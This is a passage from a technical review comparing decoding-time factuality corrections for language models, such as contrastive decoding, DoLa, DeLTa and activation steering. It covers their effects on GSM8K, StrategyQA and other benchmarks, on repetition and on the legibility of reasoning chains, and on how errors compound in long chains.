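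The obvious explanation is that the larger reference was too capable, which left the contrast less to strengthen. O'Brien and Lewis tested this with three versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, saved at different points in its training. Accuracy was 49.9 percent with the fully trained version as the reference, slightly below ordinary decoding. It was 57.0 percent with the version saved 10 percent of the way through training and 56.8 percent with the one saved at 23 percent. All three have the same number of parameters, so accuracy depends on how much the reference has learned, and size is only a rough indication of that.

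A weak reference is not enough, though. Chuang and colleagues also tried a reference with 1.3 billion parameters, and LLaMA-65B still scored only 46.4. The remaining difference may come from the strength of the contrast. Chuang and colleagues used the original method of Li, Holtzman and colleagues, which scores tokens by the ratio alone and so corresponds to an infinitely large β. O'Brien and Lewis use a finite β to limit the ratio's influence. With their 1.5-billion-parameter reference, LLaMA-65B scored 57.7 at a β of 0.25 and 56.8 at 0.5, but only 44.6 at 1.

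A made-up example illustrates how the two causes interact. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.70 in the large model and 0.60 in a capable reference, while a wrong token has 0.10 and 0.04. Both pass the mask, which requires 0.07. If tokens are scored only by the ratio of the large model's probability to the reference's, the wrong token scores higher, 2.5 to 1.2, because both models already give the right token a high probability. With β at 0.5, the right token scores higher, 0.76 to 0.16. The right token also scores higher on the ratio alone if a weaker reference gives it a probability of only 0.20, which raises its ratio to 3.5.

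Neither team ran the other's exact configuration, and their small reference models were trained on different data. Still, both sets of results indicate that a strong contrast with a capable reference model is risky.

### What contrastive decoding improves

O'Brien and Lewis found gains on GSM8K ranging from about 4 points with LLaMA-7B to about 8 with LLaMA-30B. These gains are larger than any of DoLa's on that benchmark, but they depend on the chain of thought. When they removed the reasoning from the worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-65B scored 13.5 percent with ordinary decoding, and contrastive decoding brought no consistent improvement. They suggest that the problems are too hard even for the large model without written steps, so there is little difference between the two models to exploit. They give a similar reason for the lack of improvement on MATH, a harder set of math problems,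 where LLaMA-65B's score went from 10.6 to 10.3 percent.

Results were mixed or negative on questions that depend on facts. StrategyQA accuracy changed by −0.9, +1.0, −1.1 and +2.0 points from the smallest LLaMA to the largest. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell at all four sizes. On two tests of factual recall without a chain of thought, LLaMA-65B dropped from 72.2 to 69.9 percent (TriviaQA) and from 60.0 to 57.8 percent (OpenBookQA). The method can therefore make a model worse at recalling facts while helping it solve mathematics problems, even though it also made arithmetic slips slightly more frequent.

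A simpler way to improve the answers is to sample several chains and take the most common answer. With 20 chains and no contrast, LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.0 to 68.0 percent, and adding the contrast raised it to 74.0 percent. On StrategyQA, accuracy with 20 chains was 79.3 percent with or without the contrast. Voting improved accuracy more than the contrast did, but it requires generating the whole solution many times, while the contrast adds only a few percent to the computation.

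### How much of the gain comes from the mask?

DeLTa's largest gains were with Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy rose by 8.1 points on StrategyQA and 7.3 on GSM8K. Much of the GSM8K gain came from the mask. He and colleagues ran a control that applied only the mask, with the same repetition penalty as the other modified methods. It raised the GSM8K score from 42.8 to 47.8 percent, and DeLTa added another 2.3 points. The mask accounted for less of the gain on StrategyQA, where the control raised the score from 64.0 to 66.0 percent and DeLTa reached 72.1.

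The mask probably helped so much because He and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.9, which lets a model pick unlikely ones. Under greedy decoding, the mask alone would change nothing, because the most probable token always passes it. A user who already decodes greedily could expect a smaller gain than the main reported figures.

With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the mask and DeLTa both scored 81.6 percent because of the settings chosen for DeLTa. After trying several settings on validation questions, He and colleagues fitted the line to layers 27 and 28 and read it off at layer 28, the last layer. A line fitted to two points passes through both, so it returns the final layer's original logits, and DeLTa becomes the mask alone.

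Validation selected the final layer as the endpoint for all three models on both reasoning benchmarks. DeLTa's gains on these tasks therefore came from smoothing the last few layers' logits, not from extending their trend past the final layer. This weakens the case that a model's reasoning would keep improving with more layers.

DoLa includes the mask, yet with all three models it scored lower on GSM8K than the same control, the mask alone. This held whether the reference came from the lower or the upper half of the layers. With Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa's better result was 46.1 percent, compared with 47.8 for the mask alone. DoLa improved on ordinary sampling, but the contrast between layers seems to have removed part of the mask's gain.

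### Steering and DoLa on instruction-tuned models

Liu and colleagues compared DoLa with three activation-steering methods on instruction-tuned models. They put worked examples in the prompt to elicit a chain of thought. They used greedy decoding, so a mask alone could not have improved the scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary | DoLa | ITI | TruthX | USteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | StrategyQA | 58.5 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
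| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 34.2 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AQuA | 37.8 | 31.5 | 37.8 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | StrategyQA | 68.6 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GSM8K | 79.9 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | AQuA | 54.7 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | StrategyQA | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GSM8K | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
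| Qwen-2.5-14B | AQuA | 75.2 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 77.2 |

DoLa's results with Llama-3.2-1B show that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on GSM8K but fell by 6.3 on AQuA, although both are sets of math word problems. The drop on AQuA amounts to 16 fewer correct answers out of 254 questions.

Only USteer beat ordinary decoding in all nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its changing direction, though ITI and TruthX, whose directions are fixed, also improved the score in six comparisons each, and ITI had the best result in two. Liu and colleagues also had to tune USteer's strength for each model and benchmark, using values from 0.03 to 1.5. For AQuA with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, they had to search below their usual range.

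Most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues tested 229 StrategyQA questions. With ordinary decoding, Llama-3.2-1B answered 58.5 percent correctly, so the standard error is √(0.585 × 0.415 / 229), or about 3.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 65 percent, which includes USteer's 63.3 percent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results under greedy decoding do not establish statistical significance.

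Because both methods answered the same questions, the interval should be read alongside the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. USteer got 11 more questions right in this case, but the accuracy scores alone don't show how many answers it corrected and how many it spoiled. If it corrected 11 and spoiled none, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.1 percent of the time. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 19, for the same net gain, chance would do so about 15 percent of the time.

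Phan and colleagues used 2,290 StrategyQA questions, which reduces the margin of error on each score to about 2 points. DoLa's gain of 4.0 points with Llama-2-7B and its loss of 4.9 with DeepSeek-7B are firmer evidence than most of the StrategyQA changes that Liu and colleagues report, and they suggest that DoLa's effect really differs between models.

Corrections helped most where the model was least confident. Liu and colleagues ranked Llama-3.2-1B's answers by confidence and pooled the results from StrategyQA, GSM8K, AQuA and CommonsenseQA. USteer's average gain was 2.6 points overall but 14.4 among the least confident 5 percent. The other three methods also gained between 8.5 and 9.8 points in that group, so the pattern is not specific to USteer, although it is what one would expect from a method that can reinforce a confident mistake. Uncertain answers are probably wrong more often to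 begin with, so any change has more chances to help.

The gains were smaller in the largest model, Qwen-3-32B. USteer raised its StrategyQA accuracy from 78.6 to 79.0 percent, a difference of one question, and its GSM8K accuracy from 94.5 to 95.0 percent, a difference of six. Its AQuA accuracy did not change. Qwen-3-32B can write long chains of reasoning before answering, which makes it the closest of these models to a reasoning model, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether they turned this mode on. Their prompts contained short worked examples, and He and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens. Results from such short chains may not carry over to chains of thousands of tokens, where a correction has far more opportunities to help or harm.

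### MuSiQue with and without documents

On MuSiQue, Gema and colleagues could compare the effect of a correction with the effect of writing a chain at all. They tested instruction-tuned Llama 3 models in four conditions. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the version of DeCoRe that adjusts its contrast to the model's uncertainty:

| Method | Closed book, no chain | Closed book, chain | Open book, no chain | Open book, chain |
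|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 7.4 | 14.6 | 58.8 | 69.8 |
| DeCoRe | 7.7 | 13.9 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 7.4 | 14.6 | 57.9 | 73.0 |
| DoLa | 7.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| ITI | 4.0 | 4.2 | 45.8 | 38.3 |

Writing a chain nearly doubled the closed-book score and added 11 points to the open-book score. With a chain, DeCoRe added another 4.6 points to the open-book score, the largest gain from any correction in the table, but lowered the closed-book score by 0.7 points. DeCoRe therefore helped the model ground its answers in the passages, which happened to contain the right information, but did not help it recall missing facts.

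Context-aware decoding similarly raised the open-book score by 3.2 points with a chain of thought, but lowered it by about 1 point without one. The contrast between predictions made with and without the documents may have weakened as the chain copied facts from them, but not enough to cancel the gain.

ITI cut the open-book score with a chain of thought from 69.8 to 38.3 percent. Gema and colleagues had learned its directions from TruthfulQA, whose questions are very different. But the harm from a fixed direction evidently depends on the model. With the 70-billion-parameter model, ITI changed the same score by only 0.2 points, and in the experiments by Liu and colleagues it never lowered a score by more than 1.4 points.

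The other corrections also had less effect on the 70-billion-parameter model. DeCoRe raised its open-book score with a reasoning chain from 74.4 to 74.9 percent, and context-aware decoding lowered it to 74.0. Contrastive decoding reduced the closed-book score with a reasoning chain from 20.2 to 17.2 percent, another case in which a fairly capable reference, here the 8-billion-parameter model, made a larger model worse.

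### Corrections compared with simple alternatives

If instruction-tuned models have already learned much of what a correction would add, simpler changes might work as well or better. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) compared 15 methods, including temperature changes, published corrections, small trained networks that adjust the logits, and prompts that ask for reasoning. The questions call for short factual answers and do not come from any of the four reasoning benchmarks. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, with Llama-3.3-70B judging whether each answer was both truthful and informative.

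On 200 questions, all seven DoLa settings scored between 58.0 and 60.0 percent, below the 61.0 percent for greedy decoding. Contrastive decoding and the best setting of ITI each scored 2 points below greedy decoding on 100 questions. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 gained 2 points on the first 100 questions, and no published correction or trained network in the main comparison did better.

These results are better evidence that the corrections failed to help than that they did harm. DoLa's deficit is two to six questions, and Sun used a new implementation because the official code did not support Llama 3. The advantage of the lower temperature is also uncertain, since it shrank to 1.0 point on all 817 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.5 to +3.5.

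Asking the model to reason step by step had a much larger effect, raising the score from 61 to 73 percent on the same 200 questions. A version limited to 64 tokens reached 75 percent with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding, so longer answers cannot explain the improvement. On 500 TriviaQA questions, a chain of thought raised accuracy from 75.6 to 81.2 percent, while the lower temperature added only 0.6 points.

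A chain did better than a correction in this comparison, but a user can combine them. In the tests on StrategyQA and GSM8K, the model already writes a chain, so the tests show whether adding a correction helps. Sun combined a chain with the lower temperature and reached 75 percent, but the study's list of methods does not include DoLa with a chain.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Sun had two other models, Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra, score stored answers with the same instructions. The greedy answers that had scored 61.1 percent on the full benchmark scored 50.6 and 39.4 percent, respectively. The best trained network's effect on TruthfulQA was not statistically significant under any of the judges.

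Self-critique, in which the model revises its first answer, gained 3.1 points when scored by the original judge and 2.7 when scored by Qwen-235B, but lost 3.9 when scored by GPT-6 Astra. The disagreement came mainly from revisions that were longer than the first answer, which gained 7.1 points under the original judge and lost 7.4 under GPT-6 Astra. On shorter revisions, no judge's scores showed a clear difference. The judges may have disagreed on longer revisions because a longer answer gives a strict judge more claims to reject, but without human ratings Sun could not determine which judge was right.

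Only the original judge scored the answers behind the 12-point gain from step-by-step reasoning, because Sun could not recover the text of those answers to give to the other two models.

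## What do they do to the wording and readability of the reasoning?

A correction can rewrite much of a reasoning chain and leave the final answer unchanged. Ideally, it would replace only the tokens that carry a mistake, such as "Seattle", and leave the rest as the model would have written it. Few researchers have looked at which words a correction changes, but their results suggest that corrections also change tokens that carry no mistake.

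### Which tokens change

Sun's comparison of 15 methods includes the most detailed count of changed tokens, for one of its small trained networks. This network, an adapter, reads the model's hidden state and raises or lowers each logit by at most 2. It changed the model's choice at about 450 of 2,946 generated tokens (15.3 percent). Function words such as "the" and "of" made up 53 percent of the changes, and content words 45 percent. The changes were spread almost evenly across the early, middle and late parts of the answers.

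The adapter multiplies its correction by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. A well-targeted adapter would keep the gate near 0 for most of a text and raise it where the model is about to get a name or a date wrong. Here the gate averaged 0.997, so the adapter applied nearly its full correction at almost every token. Sun concludes that it disturbs the text throughout instead of correcting particular facts. The gate is better evidence for this than the word counts, because function words are so common in English that random changes would hit many of them, and Sun does not report their share of all tokens. Changes to function words can also be serious, since adding or dropping "not" can reverse a step.

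These figures come from a single adapter writing short answers, which averaged 55 tokens on one set of 200 questions. If corrections changed tokens in a longer reasoning chain at the same rate, and the changes fell independently, the chance of 20 tokens in a row passing unchanged would be 0.847²⁰, or about 4 percent. Nearly every chain would then depart from the uncorrected version within a sentence or two.

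There is better evidence that DoLa targets facts. To check the pattern they had seen in the Nobel Prize example, Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from a dataset with labelled names and recorded which earlier layer differed most from the final one at each token. The very first layer differed most for 76 percent of tokens outside names, compared with 36 percent of tokens in names. One of layers 22 to 30 differed most for 58 percent of tokens in names, compared with 22 percent of other tokens. Predictions of names therefore tend to keep changing until late in the computation.

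This does not show how many words DoLa replaces, or whether it replaces the right ones. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, DoLa chose its reference only from the lower layers, which had worked best in validation, so it could not use the late layers, where names stand out.

### Which errors change

O'Brien and Lewis examined solutions to 100 GSM8K problems by hand and assigned each wrong answer a main cause. O'Brien and Lewis found the following numbers of errors:

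| Main cause of the wrong answer | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 54 | 52 |

They conclude that contrastive decoding makes arithmetic worse but compensates with better understanding and fewer omissions. The numbers are too small to establish this. The totals differ by two problems, while accuracy on the full benchmark rose by almost six points, so the sample contains little of the improvement they are trying to explain. Even the doubling of arithmetic errors is weak evidence. If contrastive decoding added four of these errors and removed none, chance would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

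Errors can also move between the rows. If a chain includes a step it would otherwise have left out, it can get that step's calculation wrong, and a problem that would have failed anyway then counts as an arithmetic error.

A separate test gives the arithmetic finding some support. On synthetic multiplication and subtraction problems with numbers of up to four digits, contrastive decoding lowered accuracy at all four model sizes, though only by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Better calculation is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on GSM8K, and better choices about what to calculate are a more plausible explanation.

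Contrastive decoding scored about 2 points lower than ordinary decoding on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, even after O'Brien and Lewis accounted for differences in wording. Automatic scoring rejects correct answers that are missing from its list, so they read 100 rejected answers from each method. They judged 49 correct with ordinary decoding and 46 with contrastive decoding, which implies true scores of about 85.8 and 83.7 percent. The test involved no chain of thought, so it does not show that factual recall drops as much within one.

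Even when a correction adds a fact, it may not improve the argument. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) gives an example from StrategyQA about whether Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympic Games. With greedy decoding and with SLED, the model described Blue as a comedian and wrongly concluded that he could not. With DoLa, it added that Blue has cerebral palsy, which should have settled the question, but it still concluded that he could not take part because "He does not compete in sports."

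### Copying from the question

O'Brien and Lewis also compared 26,000 GSM8K solutions sampled using the contrast with a matching set from ordinary sampling. With the contrast, the model copied fewer tokens from the question. They suggest that this may reflect better reasoning, because copied text adds no new information. Average length hardly changed (217 characters compared with 215), and about 95 percent of solutions in both sets followed the expected format. On greedy solutions, they found no significant difference on ROSCOE, a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning.

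Whether copying is wasteful depends on what the model copies. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured copying in seven recent reasoning models, using arithmetic problems hidden in long irrelevant texts. The overlap rate is the share of ten-token sequences in the reasoning chain that also occur in the prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with 64,000-token prompts, accuracy was 55 to 64 percent when the overlap rate was below 0.4. At higher rates, accuracy fell to 11 percent and then to zero.

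Correct solutions nevertheless copied more of the relevant text than incorrect ones did, and less of the irrelevant text. Fang and colleagues express this as a ratio:

r = overlap with the key evidence / overlap with the rest of the prompt

A GSM8K question is short and mostly relevant. A chain that copies less of it may have dropped padding, or it may have dropped "6 toys at 10 each", which a reader needs to check the next line. O'Brien and Lewis counted both as a reduction in copying, and splitting each question into necessary and unnecessary parts would separate them. The same split would be even more useful for DeCoRe, which favours tokens that retrieval heads help the model copy, because more copying from a passage is an improvement only if the model copies the right sentences.

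### Repetition and the penalty against it

Chuang and colleagues thought that reducing the influence of the early layers might make the text ungrammatical. They observed only repetition, and added a penalty to reduce it.

Contrast does not always cause repetition. In the original work on contrastive decoding, Li and colleagues scored three kinds of text by the difference between the large and small models' log-probabilities. Repetitive text scored 0.21 per token, compared with 0.62 for human text and 0.59 for sampled text, although it scored highest by the large model's log-probability alone. Subtracting the small model's predictions discourages loops because the small model tends to repeat itself. DoLa's early-layer predictions are nearly uniform, so subtracting them does not have this effect. This may be why repetition persists with DoLa, although Chuang and colleagues do not test the explanation.

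Chuang and colleagues set the repetition penalty to 1.2. In its usual form, the penalty divides a token's score by 1.2 if the score is positive and multiplies it by 1.2 if the score is negative. It applies to every token that has already appeared, no matter how many times.

In the Microsoft example, suppose an earlier step mentioned "Albuquerque" and the model needs the name again. If the penalty acts on DoLa's log-ratios, the score of "Albuquerque" falls from 2.08 to 1.73 and its probability from 58 to 49 percent. The probability of "Portland", which is new to the text, rises from 36 to 43 percent. If the ratio for "Albuquerque" were 6 instead of 8, the penalty would make "Portland" more likely than "Albuquerque".

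A reasoning chain has to repeat the same names and numbers from one step to the next, whereas ordinary prose can often use a synonym. In a calculation about 16 eggs, the repetition penalty applies each time the chain reuses 16, but not to a wrong number that has not yet appeared. If the software counts the prompt as well as the output, the penalty applies even to the first use of a number from the question.

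This harm may explain why the penalty made ordinary decoding less accurate in Chuang and colleagues' tests. The penalty made DoLa more accurate, presumably because the loops had been reducing accuracy more than the penalty did. Contrastive decoding improved slightly with the penalty but was still less accurate than ordinary decoding without one.

Longer chains make the problem worse. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) found that standard penalties left reasoning models stuck in repetition in some cases in 4 percent or more of outputs. Strengthening the repetition penalty eventually stops a model from using spaces and full stops. The related frequency penalty grows each time a token appears, so in a long chain it effectively bans common words. With that penalty set to 0.3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B broke down on a competition mathematics problem, repeating one token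 until the penalty became too large, then repeating another.

Ginart and colleagues propose a penalty on repeated sequences within a sliding window of recent text, based on how a compression program would shorten them. This lets a model reuse "16" but discourages it from repeating the whole sentence around it. With this penalty, open reasoning models ran under greedy decoding without getting stuck or losing capability. It would work better with DoLa in long chains than the original penalty.

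Greedy decoding simplifies comparisons when testing a factuality correction, but Ginart and colleagues note that open reasoning models generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid loops. An experimenter who uses greedy decoding could therefore mistake an effect on looping for an effect on factuality.

Penalising repetition during training can also reduce accuracy. *HAPO* (2025), on teaching models to reason concisely, describes a trial that subtracted a penalty for repeated three-token sequences from the training reward. Responses became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5 percent on GSM8K, 8 percent on the harder MATH500 and 9 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The penalty may have been too strong, and training is a different intervention from decoding, so this is only indirect evidence about decoding.

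### Truthful text that says less

A model can avoid false statements by claiming less. Sun ran contrastive decoding on TruthfulQA with contrast weights from 0.1 to 2.0. As the weight grew, the share of informative answers fell from 76 to 42 percent, while the share of truthful answers stayed between 84 and 93 percent without a trend. The share that were both fell from 66 to 40 percent. Most settings used only 50 questions, but the 34-point drop in informative answers is too large to attribute to chance. Sun interprets this to mean that a stronger contrast made the model more cautious but not more accurate.

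The adapter shows the same pattern, but more weakly. Its answers were 2.2 to 4.4 points less informative than greedy ones under all four sets of judgments, though two confidence intervals include zero. Its effect on truthfulness was positive in some sets and negative in others.

Chuang and colleagues found that LLaMA-33B answered "I have no comment" to 63 percent of TruthfulQA questions under contrastive decoding, compared with 38 percent under ordinary decoding. The prompt offered this phrase as an option. They suspect that the large model followed instructions better than the small one, so contrasting the two strengthened the tendency to use the phrase. DoLa cut these refusals to 8 percent, but the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent because the model attempted questions it had previously declined.

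In a reasoning chain, a vague statement can be as damaging as an error. "Microsoft was founded in the American Southwest" is true, but it does not identify the state, so the model cannot go on to name the capital. A test that scores each statement for truth would still count it as a success. The TruthfulQA answers were too short to show whether contrastive decoding makes chains vague. In O'Brien and Lewis's sample, missing steps became slightly less common, and a mathematics problem gives a model little reason to decline to comment.

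### Measuring legibility

Chuang and colleagues tested the quality of DoLa's prose, but only in chatbot answers. GPT-4 rated grammar and cohesion from 1 to 10 on 80 questions, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy. DoLa raised the average from 7.06 to 7.98 for LLaMA-13B and from 6.89 to 7.84 for LLaMA-33B, but barely changed it for the largest model. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so part of the improvement may come from the plausibility mask, which removes unlikely tokens. These ratings are weak evidence of whether someone could follow a chain of reasoning.

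Studies from 2025 and 2026 use more suitable measures, although not to test factuality corrections. The simplest is a count of repeated sequences. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning in different languages, uses repeated four-token sequences to detect chains stuck in a loop. The score rises with length, partly because long texts reuse words, so a comparison of DoLa with ordinary decoding should use chains of similar length. A repetition penalty would also improve the score almost automatically, even if it did so by replacing a correct number with a wrong one.

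Emmons and colleagues pair their legibility score with a coverage score from 0 to 4, which measures whether the chain contains all the reasoning a reader needs to reach the answer. In one of their examples, a model asked for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 writes only that it must compute the square root of 25. This earns full marks for legibility but 2 for coverage. When they removed an important step from real chains, coverage fell while legibility often stayed high. The two scores could therefore distinguish a correction that garbles the prose from one that leaves out steps. Graders also marked chains down for being "repetitive and circular", so DoLa's loops should lower the legibility score.

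The method grades only chains that end in a correct answer, and a correction changes which answers are correct, so a fair comparison would use only the problems that the model solved both with and without the correction. Legibility scores also depend on the grader. Qwen3-235B averaged 97.3 percent with one version of Gemini and 93.6 percent with another, a difference that could easily exceed the effect of a correction.

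A third approach tests whether a chain helps a weaker model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer openings of a chain and recorded how often they could finish the problem. A chain's transfer utility is the average of these rates over all the openings. Across 12 reasoning models and about 84,000 chains, more accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 percent, but ranked eleventh in transfer utility. A correction that raises accuracy could likewise make chains harder for a weaker model to use, perhaps because the stronger model skips steps.

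Roytburg and colleagues also used small models to judge whether complete chains were correct. In mathematics, the small models' warnings were more reliable for chains from models with high transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared after adjustment for length, which Roytburg and colleagues attribute to gaps in the small models' factual knowledge. This matters for factuality corrections because a new fact may help a weak model continue the reasoning without making it any better at detecting false facts.

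None of these scores comes from human readers. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning text, with 25 people for each kind. For how easy the steps were to follow, chains from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46 out of 5, while correct chains written by a simple algorithm scored 4.84. Yet training on the R1 chains gave the best results for three of four smaller models. The same design could be used to test corrected chains, with one group rating the ordinary version and another the corrected one.

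### Why a more readable chain need not be more faithful

Bhambri and colleagues included faithfulness among their ratings, but they measured readers' impressions of it. Participants rated whether the reasoning was free of major gaps, giving the R1 chains 3.33 and summaries of those chains 4.54. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries after R1 had answered, so the higher-rated text could not have influenced R1's answers.

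A correction acts while the model is still writing, so the model may use the corrected words. But a logit method could make a clumsy sentence fluent, remove an expression of doubt or replace a wrong city with the right one while the model computes its answer from something else.

Transfer utility does not establish faithfulness either. If a correction puts "Albuquerque" into the chain, a weaker model reading it may infer New Mexico and answer Santa Fe. The chain is then useful to the weaker model, even if the model that wrote it would have given the same answer had the chain said "Seattle" instead.

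## Does correcting a token stop errors from compounding?

Correcting an early error can prevent later ones, but the benefit depends on whether the model would have recovered anyway. A correction that also makes recovery less likely can leave more reasoning chains wrong than before.

### The argument for early correction

Suppose a chain has 50 steps, and each step has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that every step is right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent. If a correction halves the error rate to 1 percent, that chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or 61 percent.

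The same calculation gives the longest chain a model can complete at a chosen success rate. For a step accuracy of p and a success rate of s, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive a length of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate s of 50 percent, the task length H is about 34 steps when step accuracy p is 0.98 and 69 when p is 0.99, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues point out that neither assumption holds for real models.

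### Errors that lead to more errors

One false statement can make later ones more likely. Zhang, Press and colleagues called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then defended with more false claims. Yet ChatGPT could identify 67 percent of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87 percent. Many of the false claims therefore came from defending the first answer rather than from a lack of knowledge, so correcting that answer might have prevented them.

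Snowballing also occurs in newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured it in long factual answers from the Qwen3 family. In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the model with 8 billion, it was 1.71 times as likely, though the larger model still made fewer unsupported claims overall.

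Chakrabarti then tested a token-level correction that uses a stronger model as the reference. For each candidate token w, it computes

δ(w) = log p(w) − log p_strong(w)

When the two models disagree by more than a set amount, the correction lowers the probability of tokens whose δ is far from the average, without changing the average. With the best setting for each of six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent. When applied only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, the correction prevented 21 to 60 percent of the cases in which the next claim would also have been unsupported.

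This is direct evidence that changing token probabilities can stop false statements from spreading. But the stronger model adds knowledge that DoLa and SLED do not have, and the texts were long factual answers rather than chains of reasoning that lead to a single answer.

The same experiments suggest a weakness in corrections that depend on the model's own uncertainty. When a Qwen3 model began an unsupported claim, the entropy of its prediction rose, then halved within one token. The Qwen3 model's disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. DeCoRe, which strengthens its contrast when entropy is high, might therefore act at the first false token but fade while that token is still distorting the model's predictions.

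Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's own errors cause later ones, or whether long texts become harder to handle. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They counted a new step as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

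At turn 100, accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, became less accurate when it contained some. Since the experimenters chose the errors, harder problems cannot explain the effect.

Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, and they did not refer to their earlier answers. The experiment does not show whether a reasoning model resists errors in the reasoning it is still writing. In an example from *Process or Result?* (2025), changing one digit of a product in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning led the model to adopt the wrong value, although it had calculated the right one.

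Snowballing does not change the 36 percent in the simple calculation, because a chain without errors has nothing to spread. It changes how much each error costs. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for the error rate at step t:

q_t = q + c · (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_{t−1})

Here q is the error rate when all earlier steps are right, and c is how much each earlier error adds to it. The error rate at step t simplifies to q(1 + c)^{t−1}. No one has fitted this formula to data, but it shows why the timing of a correction might matter. If q and c are both 0.02, the error rate reaches 5.3 percent by step 50, and the average 50-step chain contains 1.7 errors instead of the 1 it would contain if errors didn't compound. Preventing an error at the first step also prevents about 1.6 later ones on average, and this added benefit falls to zero by the last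 step.

### Tokens that decide the outcome

The simple calculation also gives every step the same risk. Suppose instead that only 5 of the 50 steps can fail. Each would need an 18 percent chance of failure for 36 percent of chains to be error-free. Halving the risk at those five steps would raise the error-free share to 62 percent, but a correction that affected only the other 45 steps would leave it at 36 percent.

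*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that 5 to 10 percent of tokens account for most of the risk of error. Its main measurement, 9 percent, comes from how well models predict ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about reasoning. Experiments that restart a chain at different tokens test the idea more directly. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) continued wrong mathematics solutions 64 times from each token and found a critical token, one that led the solution to a wrong answer, in 199 of 200 cases. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) found that replacing the tokens it identified as critical raised accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

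Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for sudden drops in the chance of success. They generated 64 continuations after every token and recorded the share that reached the right answer. A cliff token is one at which this share falls by more than

0.1 + 1.645 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference, so that chance variation rarely counts as a cliff. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B was factorising 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where there should have been a 3. Most continuations from that point were wrong.

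Ko and colleagues took the same model's failed solutions to school mathematics problems and restarted the text just before or just after the first cliff token. New attempts were right 23 percent of the time when the token was kept, and 60 percent when it was deleted and the model chose again. A single token can therefore make a large difference, although deleting it required knowing where it was.

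A factuality correction has to find and change such tokens without trying thousands of continuations. Ko and colleagues' classification of cliff tokens indicates how many it could reach:

| How the model chose the cliff token | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice, with more than 99% probability | 47.9% | 22.0% |
| Top choice, with less certainty | 34.4% | 25.2% |
| Not the top choice, but drawn in sampling | 17.7% | 52.8% |

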